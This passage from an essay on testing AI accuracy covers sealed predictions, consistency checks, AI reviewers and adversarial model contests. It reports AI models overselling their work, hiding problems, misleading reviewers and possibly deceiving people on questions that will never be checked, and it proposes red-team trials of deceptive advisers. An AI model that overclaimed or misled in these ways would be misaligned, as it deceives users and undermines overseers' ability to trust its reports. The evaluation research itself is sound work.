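A model could also judge well but report a different conclusion when it won't be caught. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a mild version of this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In his experience, models oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. He thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it. He doesn't regard this as deliberate sabotage and suspects that training rewarded the appearance of success.

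Greenblatt was mainly describing two Claude models that are no longer current. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones were very likely to persist where experts disagree. Later evidence suggests that a model can be skilled without reporting its findings honestly, so a high accuracy score doesn't show that it will. *K-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on real scientific requests. The share of assessments that recorded overclaiming ranged from 6.4% for one model to 68.2% for another, and two models with nearly the same overall quality had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%.

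Sealed predictions partly solve this problem. If an examiner seals a model's answers to 500 questions and nobody can predict which 100 will be resolved, the model can't save its misleading answers for the other 400. This should discourage misleading answers about closed files and untested bones. But a model can easily predict that no evidence will ever settle whether a war was just, so it could still mislead on questions of that kind.

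Having a second model review the first one's work helps too. But Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

### Learning what gets announced

Developers may want to use settled disputes to train models as well as test them. If they reward a model whenever its answer matches the ruling, it might learn to predict rulings instead of facts. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when people's approval is the reward, the remaining errors are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. Genomic evidence is a much better guide than approval, but people still choose which bones to test and which results to publish.

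The Osric item shows the danger because it could only resolve to fever. Suppose 100 rulers died in disputed circumstances, 50 of fever and 50 of poison. A laboratory tests all their teeth and finds the bacterium in half of the fever cases. That settles 25 disputes, all in favor of fever. A model trained on them could learn to answer "fever" every time. But fever killed only 25 of the 75 rulers whose deaths are still disputed, so the same answer would be right only a third of the time.

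Asking instead whether the laboratory will publish a genome by a certain date avoids this problem. Testing the model on disputes settled by another kind of evidence also helps. If the model has learned the habits of DNA laboratories, its advantage should shrink on disputes settled by letters. Neither precaution would expose a mistake that every kind of examiner makes, such as investigating only famous deaths.

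### Settled questions as a laboratory

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that researchers use resolved questions to learn which kinds of argument and which ways of working with AI lead people to the truth, as well as which model is accurate.

For forecasting, Finnveden suggests comparing ways of reasoning on questions about the next 1 to 12 months, which resolve soon enough to check, and applying the lessons to questions about later years, which provide no answers to train on. Researchers could make similar comparisons with a vintage model. Finnveden wants the lessons to be ones that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly". A 100,000-word prompt that improves results for reasons nobody can explain would be a poor guide to new kinds of questions.

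The laboratory would run two kinds of trial. In one, people and AI systems try to be as accurate as possible. In the other, a red team makes the AI's advice as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers see whether people notice. Finnveden concludes that if people end up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that an AI system with its own aims could also mislead them about the long-range questions. The second trial directly tests for the danger that an accurate model might deliberately deceive people. A good result would be less conclusive, because a future system might mislead people in ways the red team hadn't thought of.

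A historical version could give historians the sources on a dispute and an AI adviser that is either honest or secretly arguing for the wrong answer. Finnveden notes that experiments on people are urgent because people, unlike models, can't easily be returned to an earlier state of knowledge. The tournaments that Gill and colleagues propose avoid this problem by using archival documents that the participants haven't read, so the organizers could run such trials now and grade them the same day.

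Lessons from settled questions would still have to carry over to open ones, but people could examine the reasons to expect that. If historians did better after estimating how often similar rumors had proved true, they would have an obvious reason to try that on an unsolved poisoning, but less reason to try it on a nuclear crisis, which has few precedents. Finnveden also expects results to differ between technical and politically charged subjects, so the trials would need to include both.

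Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment with finished research that a model hasn't seen. Researchers would train models on various easier tasks and test which training improved the models' answers to the research questions. Using older models would make more finished research available.

### Looking for contradictions

Some methods need no later answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for sets of answers that can't all be right. They started with chess, where programs are far better than people. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest programs, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions,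 and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move.

Any amateur can see that at least one of those ratings was wrong. But Leela still plays better than any human, so a few contradictions don't show that a model's judgment is poor overall.

The language models of 2023 contradicted themselves far more often. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the sum differed from 100% by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. Telling it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. But its answers to differently worded versions of the same question then disagreed widely in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%.

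A model can also pass every check and be wrong. Here are two models' invented answers about King Osric:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Did Osric die of fever? | 20% | 80% |
| Did he die of poison? | 80% | 20% |
| If it was fever, will a laboratory find the bacterium? | 50% | 50% |
| If it was poison, will a laboratory find it anyway? | 2% | 2% |
| Will a laboratory find the bacterium? | 11.6% | 40.4% |

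Both sets of answers are consistent. For Model A, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116, and for Model B, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.404. No consistency check could therefore have distinguished the models before the laboratory result. Model A gives too much weight to the hostile chronicle. When the laboratory finds the bacterium and the question resolves to fever, Model A's Brier score is 0.64 and Model B's is 0.04.

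Consistency may still be a useful sign of accuracy across many questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee from a model's stated odds, and also with a statistical measure. Once the answers were known, they compared the results with the models' Brier scores.

The most informative check was whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, equals the probability of both. Failing this check correlated with worse forecasts at about 0.9 on questions from forecasting sites and about 0.7 on questions written from news articles. Checking whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 was much less reliable, with a correlation of at least 0.6 on the first set and a negative one on the second. Part of the pattern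 arises because better models are generally better across tasks, but errors on a general-knowledge test correlated with worse forecasts at only 0.55 and 0.38.

The researchers also adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more accurate. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance would pass several of these checks. Consistency is therefore a more useful sign of accuracy when nobody has trained the model to be consistent.

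### Reviewing answers to unsolved questions

Another approach has AI systems review answers to unsolved questions. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most are about mathematics and science, but some are about history. The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions, kept those that had attracted readers and votes but no answer for at least two years, and removed vague or easy ones.

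Their main review process has three stages. A model first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question, which catches answers that address a different one. It then checks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each stage three times and rejects the answer if it fails any of these checks.

To test how well this works, Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers, so they used very hard exam questions. Of 500 answers, 65 were right. The most precise version, which required two models to agree, approved 40 answers, of which 16 were right. That 40% precision is about three times what approving answers at random would achieve. But the process approved 24 wrong answers and rejected 49 right ones, a total of 73 mistakes, while rejecting all 500 would have produced 65.

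In simpler versions, models also overrated their own answers and those of related models, and the ranking of the tested models changed erratically with the reviewer. People checked 91 answers that had passed review on the unsolved questions and found only 10 correct. Many of the others cited works that don't exist. These models were from 2025, and newer ones should be better at both answering and reviewing, but the results show that passing review can mean little until someone has measured how accurate the reviewer is.

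An answer key makes a large difference to how accurately a model grades answers. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a Claude Opus model given the key correctly graded 99.4% of 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials. Two much smaller models couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without the key.

### Setting models against one another

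Reviewing is easier when reviewers only have to find one definite mistake, and Marro and colleagues relied on this when they built an adversarial benchmark for work people can't fully follow. Eight models each wrote one problem, with an answer, in each of 44 fields of mathematics. A problem counted only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from all the other models. The others then tried to solve the problem, and that model could challenge their answers by pointing to a specific error. A panel of other models ruled on each challenge, and people decided when the panel disagreed, which took them about 90 hours in total.

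The resulting ranking largely matched the models' results in mathematics contests, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. Even GPT-3.5, the worst at solving the problems, produced nearly the same ranking as the human judges when it ruled on the challenges. This supports the idea that people could judge disputes between models that are more capable than they are.

Among pairs of unrefuted answers to the same problem, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Pairs from the strongest models almost never contradicted each other, but this is reassuring only if those models don't make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

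Model A's mistake was to trust a hostile chronicler too much. In a historical dispute, a critic could show that a model had misquoted the chronicle or put the banquet in the wrong week, but couldn't prove any single line of Model A's answer false. The same difficulty is common in policy analysis and ethics, and Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method could work in those fields.

### Grading the methods themselves

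Later evidence could show how well each of these methods identifies correct answers to historical questions. An examiner would seal a model's answers to several hundred disputes, then immediately run the consistency checks, the AI review and the contest between rival models on them. As evidence arrived, the examiner would check whether the answers each method had approved were right more often than the rest. Suppose 65% of all the answers were right. If 70% of those that survived criticism were right, surviving criticism would be only weak evidence that an answer was correct. If 95% were right, surviving criticism would be a good reason to trust an answer that evidence had not yet confirmed.

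Paleka and Sudhir's team has prepared a similar test for forecasting, with 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone can score a model's consistency now and check its accuracy once the questions resolve.

Methods measured on settled questions would still have to work as well on open ones. But they would provide evidence about the particular answer, which a model's past record can't provide. A model with an excellent record might still be wrong about who ordered a killing, and a rival could show this before the archive opens by finding a misdated letter in the model's argument.
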